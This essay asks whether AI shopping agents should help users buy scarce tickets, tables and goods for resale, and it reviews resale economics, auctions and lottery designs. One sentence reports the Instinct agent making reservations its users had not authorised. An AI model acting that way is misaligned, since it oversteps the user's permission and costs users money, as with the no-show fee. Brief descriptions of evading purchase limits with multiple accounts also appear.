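# Should AI agents help users acquire scarce goods for resale?

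## What does it mean to ask an agent to buy scarce goods for resale?

Ticket resale means buying admission to a concert, match or play and selling it on, often for more than it first cost. People also resell games consoles, limited-edition trainers, collectible toys and restaurant reservations. These goods are scarce in the sense that the seller offers a fixed quantity, and more people want them at the seller's price than can have them. For example, a $60 seat at a stadium show is scarce if the stadium holds 50,000 and 200,000 people would pay $60. Diamonds are not scarce in this sense, because anyone willing to pay the jeweller's price can have one.

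People who wanted to buy scarce goods for resale used to have to buy them by hand, hire others to do it, or obtain specialized software. In 2026, ordinary consumers gained another option, the personal agent, an AI system that browses, books and buys on a user's behalf. A user can type a one-sentence request for four tickets to the Friday show, and the agent will try to get them. Some users want to resell the tickets at a profit, and it is not obvious whether the agent should help. That decision falls first to the developer, the company that builds the agent and sets what it will and will not do.

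### The first sale and the rule for who gets what

The primary sale is the first sale, made by the organiser, maker or restaurant, or by a company acting for it. Face value is the price in that sale. A reseller is anyone who buys in order to resell, and a broker is a reseller who does this as a business. If a ticket with a face value of $100 resells for $250, the markup is $150. Many restaurants don't charge for bookings, so a booking often has a face value of zero and its entire resale price is markup.

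Buying scarce goods to resell at a markup is commonly called scalping (touting in Britain), a term that carries disapproval. "Resale" is the neutral word. Scalping did not always imply high prices. In the nineteenth century, American "scalpers" were brokers who sold railway tickets for less than the usual fare.

A seller who charges less for scarce goods than buyers would pay needs another way to decide who gets them. That method is called an allocation rule, and only a few are in common use.

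The most familiar way to allocate a scarce good is the queue, in which whoever comes first gets it. Online, goods can sell out quickly, as when the Glastonbury festival sold 137,500 tickets in under two hours in 2007. Most restaurants also use a form of queue. Many release their tables at a fixed hour some weeks ahead, and cancelled tables reappear later at unpredictable times for whoever happens to be looking.

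In a lottery, or ballot, being fast gives buyers no advantage. People register, the seller draws names, and the winners can buy a few tickets at face value. The promoters of Led Zeppelin's 2007 reunion concert in London sold tickets this way. A buyer with more entries than other people has a better chance of winning.

Sellers who use a queue or a lottery usually also set a purchase limit, the most units that one customer may buy. They intend the limit to apply to each person, but websites enforce it by account, payment card and address, and one person can have or borrow several of each. Using these to get around a seller's technical or identity checks is a form of circumvention.

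Another rule is the auction, which sells the good to the highest bidder. Ticketmaster, the American ticket seller, has sold some seats this way. Of these rules, only the auction allocates goods by what buyers will pay, and many sellers of scarce goods avoid it.

Whatever rule a seller uses to allocate scarce goods, resale reallocates some of them under a different rule, because a resold ticket goes to someone willing to pay the reseller's price. If another buyer would otherwise have got that ticket at face value, the reseller has displaced that buyer. How often this happens and how much it matters depend a lot on the case.

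### Scripts and agents

Resellers automated their buying well before they could ask an AI agent to do it. They used buying scripts, or bots, which are programs written for a particular shop's website. A script loads the page when the sale opens, picks the seats, fills in a name and card number, and submits the order. Its owner may run thousands of copies from different internet addresses. A programmer has to specify each step, and do so again when the shop redesigns the page. The script does nothing else, and whoever wrote or rented it knew its purpose.

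A personal agent is a general tool. *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026) contrasts it with a chatbot, which mostly gives answers, while the agent carries out the task. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (ABC News, 2026) contrasts it with a hand-written program. Because a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) drives the agent, it can finish a job without step-by-step instructions. The user supplies the goal, and the agent works out which site to open and which boxes to fill in.

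Agents remove the skill barrier to buying for resale, since a person who could never have written a script can write a sentence. The choice of tool also no longer shows what the user intends, because the agent used to buy four concert tickets on Friday may have booked the same user's dentist appointment on Thursday. A company now stands between the user and the purchase, too. The owner of a home-made script could run it without anyone's approval, whereas an agent's developer can decide in advance that the agent will refuse some requests.

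Agents are probably worse than scripts at being first by a fraction of a second, which is what scripts do best. An agent has to read each page and decide what to do, and it may also stop to ask the user for permission. This delay doesn't matter in a lottery, but it could make the user miss out on a ticket in a queue that empties in minutes.

### What the agents of late 2026 can do

Meta launched the best-known of these agents, Muse, in the United States in September 2026, for adults only. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, people tell it what they need in ordinary messages, and it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for them. It keeps working after the user closes the app and returns when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before a purchase. It can pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, which generates a single-use card number. The approval step protects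 the user's money but not other buyers, because a user who wants forty tickets will approve the purchase.

OpenAI followed with Dots on September 29. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists its tasks as including travel arrangements, scheduling, budgeting, and writing and debugging software. The Japanese version of the launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes an always-on agent that has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots is more of an office product than Muse. It was available at first only to paying ChatGPT users, while Muse is free and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). Meta would therefore earn money when Muse buys something, even if the user resells the item.

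Instinct is smaller and, as of early December, open by invitation only. Users message it as they would a friend. Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) reports that it is marketed as taking over tedious jobs such as booking flights and dinners or hours-long internet searches for a specific item. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that Instinct made reservations users had not authorised, and also reports a $200 restaurant no-show fee.

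ChatGPT can book restaurant tables on both free and paid plans. According to *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you* (Komando, 2026), the user describes the evening in plain English, ChatGPT shows open times from the booking services OpenTable, Resy and Yelp, and it reserves the one the user picks. It can also join a Yelp waitlist at places that don't take reservations. The feature has no payment step, so it can't book prepaid tasting menus or ticketed dinners, and it can't change or cancel a booking.

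Many people have tried these products, but far fewer shop with them. The download estimate in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) comes from Sensor Tower, an app-data firm, and covers Muse's first 40 days. The article adds that 30% of American users were still using Muse after a week. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, within weeks of the launch, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week.

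Stripe counted $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. The agents' orders equal about 0.05% of that earlier total, and their share of 2026 payments is lower if Stripe's total grew.

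*Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud-prevention company Forter, gives a much more dramatic figure. It found that agents placed 197 times as many orders with Forter's merchants over that long weekend as in the 2025 peak season. I see no conflict between the two figures, because a multiple that large mostly reflects how few such orders there were in 2025.

Muse accounted for 53% of the agents' orders in the last full week of November, ahead of xAI's Grok at 19%, ChatGPT at 18% and Instinct at 6%.

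Forter also recorded how the agents check out. Some use a commerce protocol, through which the shop gives them direct access to its checkout. Others, including Muse and Instinct, use the shop's ordinary pages as a human shopper would. The share of agent orders placed through ordinary pages rose from 15% in early September to 80% by late November, when Muse was on the market. Agents that use these pages look to a shop much like the bots it tries to block, and some sites, including eBay, have banned outside agents.

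Consumers are wary of AI shopping agents, with some reason. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion. Those goods stay in stock, while a sale of scarce goods can end in minutes, which leaves an agent less time to correct a mistake. Stripe's total and Forter's shares don't separate buying for resale from other buying, so they don't show how common it is.

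### Six requests

The arguments about resale are easier to judge against particular cases. Here are six things a user might ask of an agent.

1. Buy two concert tickets. The user hopes to go, and may sell them if that becomes impossible.
2. Buy four tickets, which is the purchase limit, in the user's own name, and list them at double the face value.
3. Buy forty tickets to the same concert through relatives' accounts, for the user to sell.
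4. Book every Friday table at a sought-after restaurant and sell the bookings.
5. Buy discounted toys in one shop to sell in another at a higher price.
6. Watch a restaurant's booking site day and night until a table comes up, and book it for a dinner the user will eat.

Whether the user will resell the good, how the agent gets it, and what kind of good it is can vary separately. Sorting these requests by how much they sound like scalping mixes the three together.

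Resale intent is the user's plan, at the time of purchase, to sell the good on. Suppose one person buys two tickets planning to attend, with resale as a fallback, and another buys four with a plan to resell. Both stay within the limit and use their own names, so the organiser sees two ordinary orders. Only the second buyer has resale intent, though the first might also list the tickets at double the price after catching flu. Identical listings on a resale site can therefore come from buyers with and without resale intent.

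The forty-ticket request involves the same concert and the same plan to resell, but a different way of getting the tickets. With a limit of four, forty tickets require ten accounts, in the names of people who are not the real buyer. The number of tickets also rises, but only because the extra accounts make that possible. The method can also raise a question when there is no resale. The diner whose agent watches the booking site all night has nothing to sell but is still using a machine to get ahead of people who need to sleep, so an objection to the all-night watching can't be about resale. Meta advertises something close to this when it says Muse keeps going after the app is closed.

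Buying the toys to resell is arbitrage, just as buying the four tickets is: the reseller buys at a low price in one place and sells at a higher price in another. But a concert has a limited number of seats, while the shop may have more of the toys in the back and may have cut the price to clear the shelf. In that case the toys are not scarce in the sense above, and the reseller displaces nobody. If they are the last six of a toy in high demand that December, the purchase is much more like buying the tickets.

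A restaurant table is different because it often costs nothing to reserve. A reseller can hold many bookings with little money at risk, and if they don't sell, the restaurant may have an empty room on a Friday night. The request for every Friday table combines a plan to resell, an attempt to take the whole supply, and a good that was originally free. Two people can both dislike this request for different reasons, which may become clear only when they consider the four tickets or the toys.

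## Why does resale pay, and who gains and loses by it?

Resale is profitable when a buyer will pay enough above face value to cover the reseller's fees and effort. If a fan will pay $150 for a $50 ticket, the reseller has $100 to cover those costs. The organiser could have collected most of that money by charging more. Many organisers choose not to, and some try but price their seats too crudely to get it.

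### Why sellers charge less than they could

Customers resent a price that has gone up only because the good is scarce. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, measured this resentment in a telephone survey of Toronto and Vancouver residents. One question described a shop that has been out of Cabbage Patch dolls, a toy craze of the time, for a month. The staff find one in the storeroom a week before Christmas, and the managers auction it. Of 101 people asked, 74% called this unfair. When the researchers added that the proceeds would go to UNICEF, only 21% did. The winning bidder pays just as much either way, so most of the objection must have been to the shop keeping the money.

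In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (1986), the same three researchers asked 191 Vancouver adults how a football team should sell its last few tickets to a game that had suddenly become popular. Of the respondents, 68% thought a queue was the fairest method, 28% chose a lottery and 4% chose an auction. Three-quarters called the auction the least fair. Economists who care about efficiency would rank the three methods in the opposite order, because an auction gives the tickets to whoever will pay most and a queue takes up buyers' time.

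Kahneman and colleagues explained such answers by suggesting that customers feel entitled to the usual price and accept that the firm is entitled to its usual profit. So 79% found it acceptable for a grocer to pass on a rise in the wholesale price of lettuce, but 82% found it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels the morning after a blizzard. A majority also objected to a popular restaurant adding $5 to Saturday night reservations, and 68% said they would go five minutes further to avoid a drugstore that raised its prices while its only competitor was shut. These are answers to hypothetical questions from two Canadian cities forty years ago, and people may be less willing to act on their principles when they are actually buying something. Still, a band that hopes to fill halls for another twenty years has an obvious reason not to risk alienating its fans with higher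 prices.

Sellers also want full houses. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, held a workshop on ticketing in 2019. According to the staff summary, *“That’s the Ticket” Workshop* (2020), the keynote speaker, an economist, pointed out that concerts and matches are social events, and that neither performers nor spectators enjoy a half-empty room. An organiser who can't be sure of demand three months ahead therefore has reason to risk pricing tickets too low rather than too high.

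The economist Gary Becker (1991) took the social point further in *A Note on Restaurant Pricing and Other Examples of Social Influences*, assuming that each person's demand for a restaurant or a play rises with other people's demand for it. On this assumption, the queue outside is part of the attraction. If the owner raises the price until the queue disappears, the place looks less popular, some of the remaining customers lose interest, and the owner may end up with empty tables. Becker used the same assumption to explain why restaurants go out of fashion much more easily than they come into it.

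### One ticket and two fans

Suppose one ticket costs $50. Ana would pay up to $200 for it and Ben up to $80, and each has an even chance of getting it. A buyer's surplus is the most they would have paid minus the price they did pay, so Ana's would be $150 and Ben's $30. Without resale, the expected surplus is half of $150 plus half of $30, or $90.

Now a broker gets the ticket and sells it to Ana for $150. The ticket always reaches the person who values it most, which economists call an efficient allocation. But Ana's surplus is now $50 and Ben's is zero, while the broker makes $100 before costs. Ana is certain of a seat but is worse off than before, because an even chance of a $50 ticket was worth $75 to her.

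If there is no broker and Ben sells to Ana for $150 whenever he wins, the ticket again always ends up with Ana. This time the two of them keep the whole $150, and both do better on average than they would without resale.

| Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Broker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resale | $75 | $15 | – | $90 |
| Ben sells to Ana whenever Ben wins | $100 | $50 | – | $150 |
| Broker sells to Ana, no costs | $50 | $0 | $100 | $150 |
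| Broker sells to Ana after spending $60 to win the ticket | $50 | $0 | $40 | $90 |

The table leaves out the organiser's $50, which is the same in every row. The last row is a problem for defenders of resale. Moving the ticket from Ben to Ana creates $60 of value on average ($150 less $90). If the broker spends $60 on software, extra accounts or staff to be first, that spending cancels the whole efficiency gain. Such spending is rent-seeking, which means effort spent on capturing an existing gain without adding to it.

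Nothing stops the broker from spending more than $60. The broker stands to gain $100, $40 of which Ana and Ben would otherwise have kept. A broker facing rivals would rationally spend up to $100. Spending the full amount would leave a total of $50, compared with the $90 that the two fans had without resale.

Cheap personal agents don't obviously solve this. If each attempt at the ticket costs $1 in fees and attention, a hundred people can try for the $100 before the expected profit reaches zero, and together they will have spent $100. The waste is smaller if fewer people try.

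The example measures value by what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. Ben might be the bigger fan but have the smaller salary. The arithmetic shows that Ben loses, but whether he is wronged is an ethical question.

### What happened at 56 rock concerts

The economists Phillip Leslie and Alan Sorensen tried to measure these effects. *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale*, a 2010 draft, gives the fullest account of their method. They matched Ticketmaster's records for 56 large concerts in the summer of 2004 to resales on eBay and StubHub, then the two leading resale sites. The records covered just over a million tickets for 12 artists, including Madonna, Prince and the Dave Matthews Band.

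Only about 5% of the tickets there turned up for resale, although the figure reached 17% for one concert. The average markup was 41%. Ordinary concertgoers made 46% of the resales, and brokers made the rest. Reselling was riskier than commonly thought, since brokers sold 21% of their tickets at a loss and concertgoers 31% of theirs.

The data also suggest that some tickets are underpriced because organisers set too few price levels. Most of the concerts had only two, and one organiser sold all 24,873 seats at a single price. The best seat in a price band cost the same as the worst, and the best seats were the ones people resold. Leslie and Sorensen simulated a separate, higher price for the top tenth of seats. In the simulation, organisers' revenue rose by 13%, and buyers' spending on the race for tickets fell by 14%.

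Leslie and Sorensen built a three-stage model to work out who gained. First, buyers decide how much effort to put into being early, knowing that only their place relative to everyone else matters. Then they buy in that order, each choosing from the unsold seats and knowing that the ticket can be resold. Before the third stage, some fans learn that they can't go, and demand may turn out stronger or weaker than expected. Ticket holders then offer their tickets to people who missed out or waited. Leslie and Sorensen adjusted the model until its simulated concerts resembled the real ones, then reran it in two versions, one with no resale and one with effortless resale.

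Their toy example shows why the answer could go either way. Three people want one ticket and would gain $30, $20 and $10 from it after paying its price. Being early costs $6. Without resale, only the two who value the ticket most try to be early, and the expected surplus is $25 less $12, or $13. If the winner can resell freely, the ticket is worth $30 to all three, so all three pay the $6. The ticket then goes to the person who values it most, but the surplus is $30 less $18, or $12, which is $1 less than without resale.

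The simulations of the real concerts gave these results in the 2010 draft, all relative to a world without resale:

| | Resale as observed in 2004 | Effortless resale |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the seats to the people in them | +1% | +11.7% |
| Net gain to everyone, after effort and selling costs | +0.5% | about +11% |
| Net surplus of the people who attend | −1% | −17% |

The extra effort and selling costs offset 60% of the gain from resale as it stood in 2004, and at some concerts they exceeded the gain. If resale were effortless, nearly half of all tickets would be resold, and fans who resell would benefit most. Consumers as a whole would gain 15%, but those who actually went to the show would lose 17%, because much higher prices would outweigh the benefit of better-matched seats.

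Economists more often cite the published version, *Resale and Rent-Seeking* (Leslie and Sorensen, 2014), which gives different estimates. It estimates that resale at the observed level raises the efficiency of the allocation by 5%, and that higher costs offset a third of that gain. The fivefold change between versions is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentages. In both versions, resale did some good on balance, but rent-seeking and selling costs offset a substantial part of the benefit.

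The coin toss in the example of Ana and Ben overstates the benefit of resale in a real queue, where Ana tries harder than Ben and usually gets there first, so there is less misallocation to correct. When Leslie and Sorensen replaced the race with a random order of buyers, which is much closer to a lottery than to a queue, effortless resale raised net surplus by 58% instead of 11%, and even the people who attended were better off.

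The other result is that adding a few brokers left concertgoers slightly better off, because brokers can resell tickets with less expense and effort than fans can. Concertgoers were worse off than with no brokers at all only when brokers made up a tenth of all buyers. In 2004, there was an estimated one broker for every 250 consumers. The organisers gained most, because brokers buy a lot of tickets.

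Personal agents would reduce two costs that the draft estimates. The first is the cost to a fan of reselling one ticket, about $61, which covers the nuisance of learning to use a site and perhaps a reluctance to part with the ticket. An agent that writes the listing and answers buyers would reduce it. The second is the cost to a typical buyer of being there on the first day of sale, about $24, which an agent that waits for the sale to open would reduce. These changes would move the market some way from the first column of the table towards the second, where resellers do best and the audience does worst. It is unclear how far, because the data predate smartphones and the simulations hold face values fixed, when organisers might well change them.

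Economists outside the study have expressed similar reservations. The Kent A. Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked whether laws limiting ticket resale make potential audiences worse off on average. Pete Klenow of Stanford answered yes, but thought queuing and transaction costs could reduce the gains from resale. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale expected gains that "would be distributed unequally".

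### When one reseller holds most of the supply

Resale can do harm even when goods are first sold by auction rather than through a queue. *Making Auctions Robust to Aftermarkets* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2021) proves this for the uniform-price auction, in which every winner pays the same price per unit, and which governments use to sell permits to emit carbon. Without resale, this auction comes reasonably close to the best possible allocation, but adding a resale market can make the outcome far worse.

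The trouble comes from how people bid when they know they can resell. A speculator bids high for a large share of the units, planning to hold out for high resale prices. The other bidders may not raise their bids in response, because doing so would raise the price of the units they are already winning. The speculator then sells some units at high prices and leaves others unsold. In the worst cases the proof covers, a sale of m units achieves at most on the order of 1/log m of the possible benefit, a fraction that shrinks towards zero as m grows. The theorem shows that such outcomes can occur among rational bidders, but not how often they do.

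This kind of market power matters when a user wants every Friday table at a restaurant. Suppose the user could resell all ten tables at $50 a booking, but only six at $100. Selling six brings in $600 and selling ten brings in $500, so the reseller earns more by leaving four tables empty. Since the bookings were free, the restaurant bears the cost of the empty tables. Someone with four tickets to a stadium show has no such power, so any harm from that purchase comes through displacement and the race to be first.

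### The $11 billion estimate

A much larger estimate came out in August 2026. *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group, estimates that brokers and ticketing platforms together add about $11 billion a year to the price of live events in the United States. Axios' *Ticketing fees and resale upcharges cost fans $11.3 billion, Vanderbilt finds* (2026) gives the total as $11.3 billion.

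More than half of Shearer's total comes from the platforms' service charges rather than resale markups. Shearer put those charges at $13.6 billion a year and counted half, $6.8 billion, as excessive. For resale, Shearer took the $4.9 billion that buyers paid above face value and subtracted the $414 million that other buyers saved by paying less than face value. That leaves about $4.5 billion, or 40% of the total.

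The $4.5 billion is an estimate of how much money changed hands, not of how much fans lost. The same method would put the cost in Ana and Ben's case at $100, the gap between $150 and $50. But the fans' surplus fell by only $40, because without the broker the ticket would have gone half the time to Ben, who valued it much less than Ana did. Some of the money above face value may also have gone to other fans, if ordinary sellers are still as active as they were in 2004. The estimate also relies on the assumption that buyers would otherwise have paid face value, although organisers might raise their prices if nobody could resell above them.

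One defence of resale is liquidity, meaning that a ticket holder can easily find a buyer and a latecomer can nearly always find a seat at some price. Speaking for StubHub, SeatGeek and other marketplaces, Berry (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Impact of Ticket Sales Practices and Bots on Concert Fans* that secondary markets play a "vital" role. Shearer answers that fans could still pass on tickets at face value under a price cap. That works for the fan with flu, who mainly wants the money back. It does less for someone who decides late to see a sold-out show, since fewer holders will part with a seat at face value. Elfenbein's 2005 study of American football tickets, which Leslie and Sorensen review, found that stricter resale laws were associated with fewer resales and higher resale prices.

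Some participants at the FTC workshop also argued that brokers relieve teams and entertainers of risk by paying up front for tickets they may not be able to resell. The losses in the 2004 data support this. Ordinary buyers also take less risk when they can resell their tickets. The World Economic Forum's *Why the concert ticket resale market benefits everyone* (2015) describes research by Victor Bennett of Duke University. He found that online resale raised prices for the most popular artists and lowered them for less popular ones, and that promoters then moved acts to venues they were more likely to fill. But the argument about risk is weakest for shows that are certain to sell out, which are the shows a user would most want an agent to buy tickets for.

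The third reply is that resale often saves buyers money. Ticket News' *Study* covers a report by Protect Ticket Rights, an advocacy group that favours resale, based on 186,113 transactions. It found that some tickets resold for less than their original price at 62% of events in 2024, saving buyers $414 million in total, the same figure that Shearer subtracts. amNY reports a Sports Fans Coalition finding that New Yorkers paid less than face value for 44% of their tickets to major sports events. These discounts are compatible with Shearer's $4.9 billion, about twelve times the $414 million, because a few very popular events can account for most of the larger sum. The discounts also have little bearing on scarce goods, since a ticket that resells below face value was probably not scarce.

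Moss (2026), in *State Regulation of the Resale Ticket Market*, argues that state limits on resale carry risks for competition and for fans in a market that Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster already dominate. Shearer replies to the free-market case that high prices normally do some good by encouraging suppliers to produce more, but that this can't happen if the broker collects the money. Giberson, discussing Leslie and Sorensen's work, similarly concluded that consumers gain more in the long run when profits go to musicians and venues, which then compete to serve them. This seems right but incomplete, because organisers do get some money when brokers buy tickets that would otherwise have stayed unsold.

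### Trainers, cards and consoles

None of these studies measured the resale of trainers, trading cards or games consoles, so the percentages apply only to tickets. Some of the reasoning carries over to other goods. The doll in the 1986 survey was a toy in a shop, and a console maker who auctioned the first batch before Christmas could expect much the same reaction. Becker's argument suits limited-edition trainers at least as well as restaurants, since part of the trainers' appeal is that other people want them. People will also spend effort trying to capture the difference wherever the price is well below what buyers would pay.

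Kahneman and colleagues asked why people accept that the owner of a house or a painting sells it for whatever it will fetch, but don't accept this from the seller of an apple, a dinner reservation or a football ticket. Their explanation was that houses and paintings have an active resale market and hold their value, so a buyer who pays a high price has an asset worth about that much and doesn't seem to have lost anything. Unlike tickets, sought-after trading cards and trainers now fit that description fairly well. If the explanation is right, the makers of cards and trainers could charge more with less offence than a band could, and many of the buyers whom a reseller displaces were themselves thinking of the resale price.

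Tickets also become worthless after the show, so resellers have to cut their prices as the date approaches, while the owner of a sealed pack of cards can wait for a better price. Console makers can usually produce more, so resellers mostly change who gets a console first, and the markup shrinks as new stock arrives. Leslie and Sorensen suspected that the main driver of ticket resale was badly priced front-row seats. Consoles of the same model are identical, so resellers can profit only if the price is too low for every unit.

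If the shop has plenty of the discounted toys, nobody has to race for them, so no effort goes to waste on being first.

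## Could sellers arrange a sale so that resale does not pay?

Resale is profitable when someone can buy a ticket for less than another person would pay and then transfer it, so a seller can discourage resale by making either step harder. An auction raises the original price until little profit remains. Sellers can instead keep the price low and hold a lottery with identity checks, which makes tickets hard to accumulate, or tie each ticket to a name, which makes it hard to transfer. Sellers have tried all of these methods, and each has drawbacks for honest buyers.

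### Auctions

Ticketmaster began auctioning some concert tickets in 2003. Its chief executive said at the time that bands were starting to think, "Maybe that money should be coming to me instead of Bob the Broker." Bhave and Budish (2017), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, tested whether the auctions took that money away from brokers.

Each auction ran for several days and covered only the best seats, about 97 of them at an average concert. Bidding opened near the face value of similar seats. Bidders named a price per ticket and a number of tickets, and could raise a bid later but not lower or withdraw it. The website showed the lowest bid that would currently win a seat in each row. At a 2007 show by the Police in Boston, bidding opened at $250, and at one point it took $540 to win a seat in the second row and $420 in the third. When bidding closed, Ticketmaster gave the best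 seats to the highest bidder and worked downwards, charging each winner what they had bid.

Bhave and Budish used Ticketmaster's records for 576 American concerts on 22 tours to match auctioned tickets to eBay resales for the same concert, section and row. A buyer who paid the auction price and resold on eBay made an average of $6.07 a ticket, about 2% of the average price of $274 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone who bought the same tickets at face value would have made $135.85 a ticket. The auctions raised $16.9 million, while selling the same tickets at face value would have raised $8.5 million.

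Individual tickets still brought large gains and losses. People who had won at least ten auctions, many of them probably brokers, made $19.49 a ticket, which may be no more than a fair return on their time and risk. Beginners sometimes paid far too much. About 14% of winning bids for the best group of seats were at least 25% higher than necessary, and 1% were at least twice as high as necessary. The frequent winners made none of the bids in that 1%.

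A bigger cost falls on fans who would otherwise have had a bargain. Take Ana, who would pay $200 for a $50 ticket, and a broker who would sell it to her for $150. In an auction the broker can afford to bid almost $150, so Ana has to bid about that much to win. She pays what the broker would have charged, and the organiser collects the extra $100. Nobody spends $60 on being first, but none of that saving reaches Ana. *Market design and live events* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of an interview with Budish, likewise describes the benefits of auctions as unlikely to reach consumers.

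*Increasing Ticketing Allocative Efficiency Using Marginal Price Auction Theory* (Fu, 2023) proposes an auction that would at least protect beginners from overbidding. Buyers submit sealed bids over a set period, the highest bids win, and every winner pays the lowest winning bid. In the paper's example, a seller has three tickets with a minimum price of $20, and six people value a ticket at $35, $15, $40, $20, $25 and $20, in order of arrival. First come, first served sells the tickets to the people who value them at $35, $40 and $20, for $60 in total. The auction sells the last ticket to the person who values it at $25 instead, and charges every winner $25, for $75 in total. The auction's winners value their tickets at $5 more in total but pay $15 more, so the buyers' surplus falls from $35 to $25.

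Losing bidders in such an auction have no reason to go to a reseller afterwards. If they bid what the ticket was worth to them, the winning price was at least that high, and a reseller who paid it will want at least as much back. Fu makes exceptions for people who missed the auction, changed their minds or want a better seat. The proof also assumes that each bidder wants one ticket, so Fu would require a separate identity for every ticket. Without that rule, one speculator could buy a large share of the seats and hold some back, as in the bad cases Babaioff and colleagues found.

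Ticketmaster's auctions worked but later disappeared. They were most common between about 2005 and 2008. In July 2017, Bhave and Budish found none among its arena and stadium concerts in five large American cities. They suspect that fans like the simplicity of a fixed price and find auctions distasteful, which fits what people in Vancouver told Kahneman and colleagues about football tickets. Some sellers achieve part of the same effect by using resale data to set fixed prices. The musical *Hamilton* did this, charging $849 for some of its best seats.

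### Collecting requests and drawing lots

A seller who wants to keep the price low has to change the first-come, first-served system instead. Public offices have to do this if they want to keep appointments free of charge. After the Syrian civil war began, interview slots for German visas in the Middle East were taken almost as soon as they appeared online. Resellers charged up to $500 for a slot in Beirut, and many people with bookings never turned up.

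The German Foreign Office asked economists for help. In *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, a 2019 draft of a paper published in 2021, Hakimov, Heller and colleagues explained how resellers get around a system that requires every applicant's name. A reseller's software fills the slots with invented names the moment they open. When a client pays, the reseller cancels one booking and rebooks the slot in the client's name before anyone else can take it. Releasing cancelled slots after a delay doesn't help, because the software is still the quickest to find them. Even a ban on rebooking isn't enough, since applicants who expect to miss out can give the reseller their names before booking opens.

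Hakimov and colleagues proposed collecting requests in batches. The office announces a set of slots and accepts requests for a fixed period, such as a day, with one request per name. It then assigns the slots by lottery. Cancelled slots go into the next batch, so the person who cancels has no special chance of getting them back.

Suppose 400 real people apply for 100 slots, so each has a one-in-four chance. If a reseller adds 600 invented names, everyone's chance falls to one in ten, including the reseller's own clients', and about 60 slots go to invented people, whose places nobody can use. The reseller therefore does best by entering only the clients' real names. But then a client has the same chance as someone who applies alone, and so has no reason to pay the reseller.

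Hakimov and colleagues tested this on 240 people in a Berlin laboratory. In each group, one person played the reseller and up to five played applicants competing for four slots. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to an applicant. The reseller paid 150 points to enter the market, then set a price. Each group played several rounds under first come, first served, then several under batching, and then repeated both.

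| Results from the second time through | First come, first served | Batching |
|---|---|---|
| Resellers entering, five applicants | 79% | 20.5% |
| Resellers entering, three applicants | 47% | 7.5% |
| Average reseller profit, five applicants | 22.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Average applicant earnings, five applicants (adjusted) | 37 points | 69 points |

Resellers took some time to learn that resale didn't pay under batching. With five applicants, 29 of the 40 resellers entered in the first round of batching and 6 in the last. Learning alone can't explain the difference between the systems, because the 79% was recorded after the resellers had already tried batching once, and they entered again when first come, first served returned. Some applicants also refused to deal with resellers at all. Under first come, first served, applicants turned down about a quarter of the offers that would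 have left them better off.

Batching also has drawbacks. Applicants have to wait for the draw, and a lottery ignores how badly someone needs a slot. When resellers controlled the slots, they tended to go to people who valued them more. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving extra lottery entries to people who have waited longest or have urgent needs. In *Allocation of online appointments*, Hagenbach and Kübler (2021) say batching would also help honest applicants, who would no longer have to struggle with an overloaded website at midnight. They suggest a week-long window for residence-permit appointments in France.

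### Why concert lotteries are easier to flood

The 600 invented names were useless to the reseller because an official checks each applicant's identity at the appointment. Most concerts have no such check. If the 100 slots were transferable tickets, the 600 entries would win about 60 of them, and the reseller could sell them all. Lotteries for the Olympics and the football World Cup have had this problem, according to Hagenbach and Kübler. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) reports that Hakimov and colleagues don't expect batching to work at major concerts and matches, where checking everyone's identity is too burdensome.

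In October 2026, fans of the singer Raye had to sign up in advance for a chance to buy tickets to a single show at the Royal Albert Hall in London, which holds about 5,000 people. The list reached 1.8 million sign-ups, or 360 for every seat. kmfm's *Raye says Royal Albert Hall gig sign-up was 'overwhelmed' by ticket touts* (2026), a Sky News report, says that most of the sign-ups came from bots. Raye was more cautious, blaming resellers for using AI bots to create "hundreds of thousands" of fake registrations. If most of the sign-ups were fake and Raye's team had drawn names at random, more than half the seats would have gone to resellers.

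The team instead went through the list by hand to pick out people who looked like real fans. Donaldson reports in *Raye Calls Out AI Scalpers Who 'Overwhelmed' Signups for Royal Albert Hall* (2026) that they would get a link and a code, and that any remaining tickets would go on general sale. This probably kept out many bots, but it gives up much of what makes a lottery fair, because someone who discovered Raye last month may look no more like a real fan than a fake account does. Hand-checking is also hard to imagine for a stadium tour.

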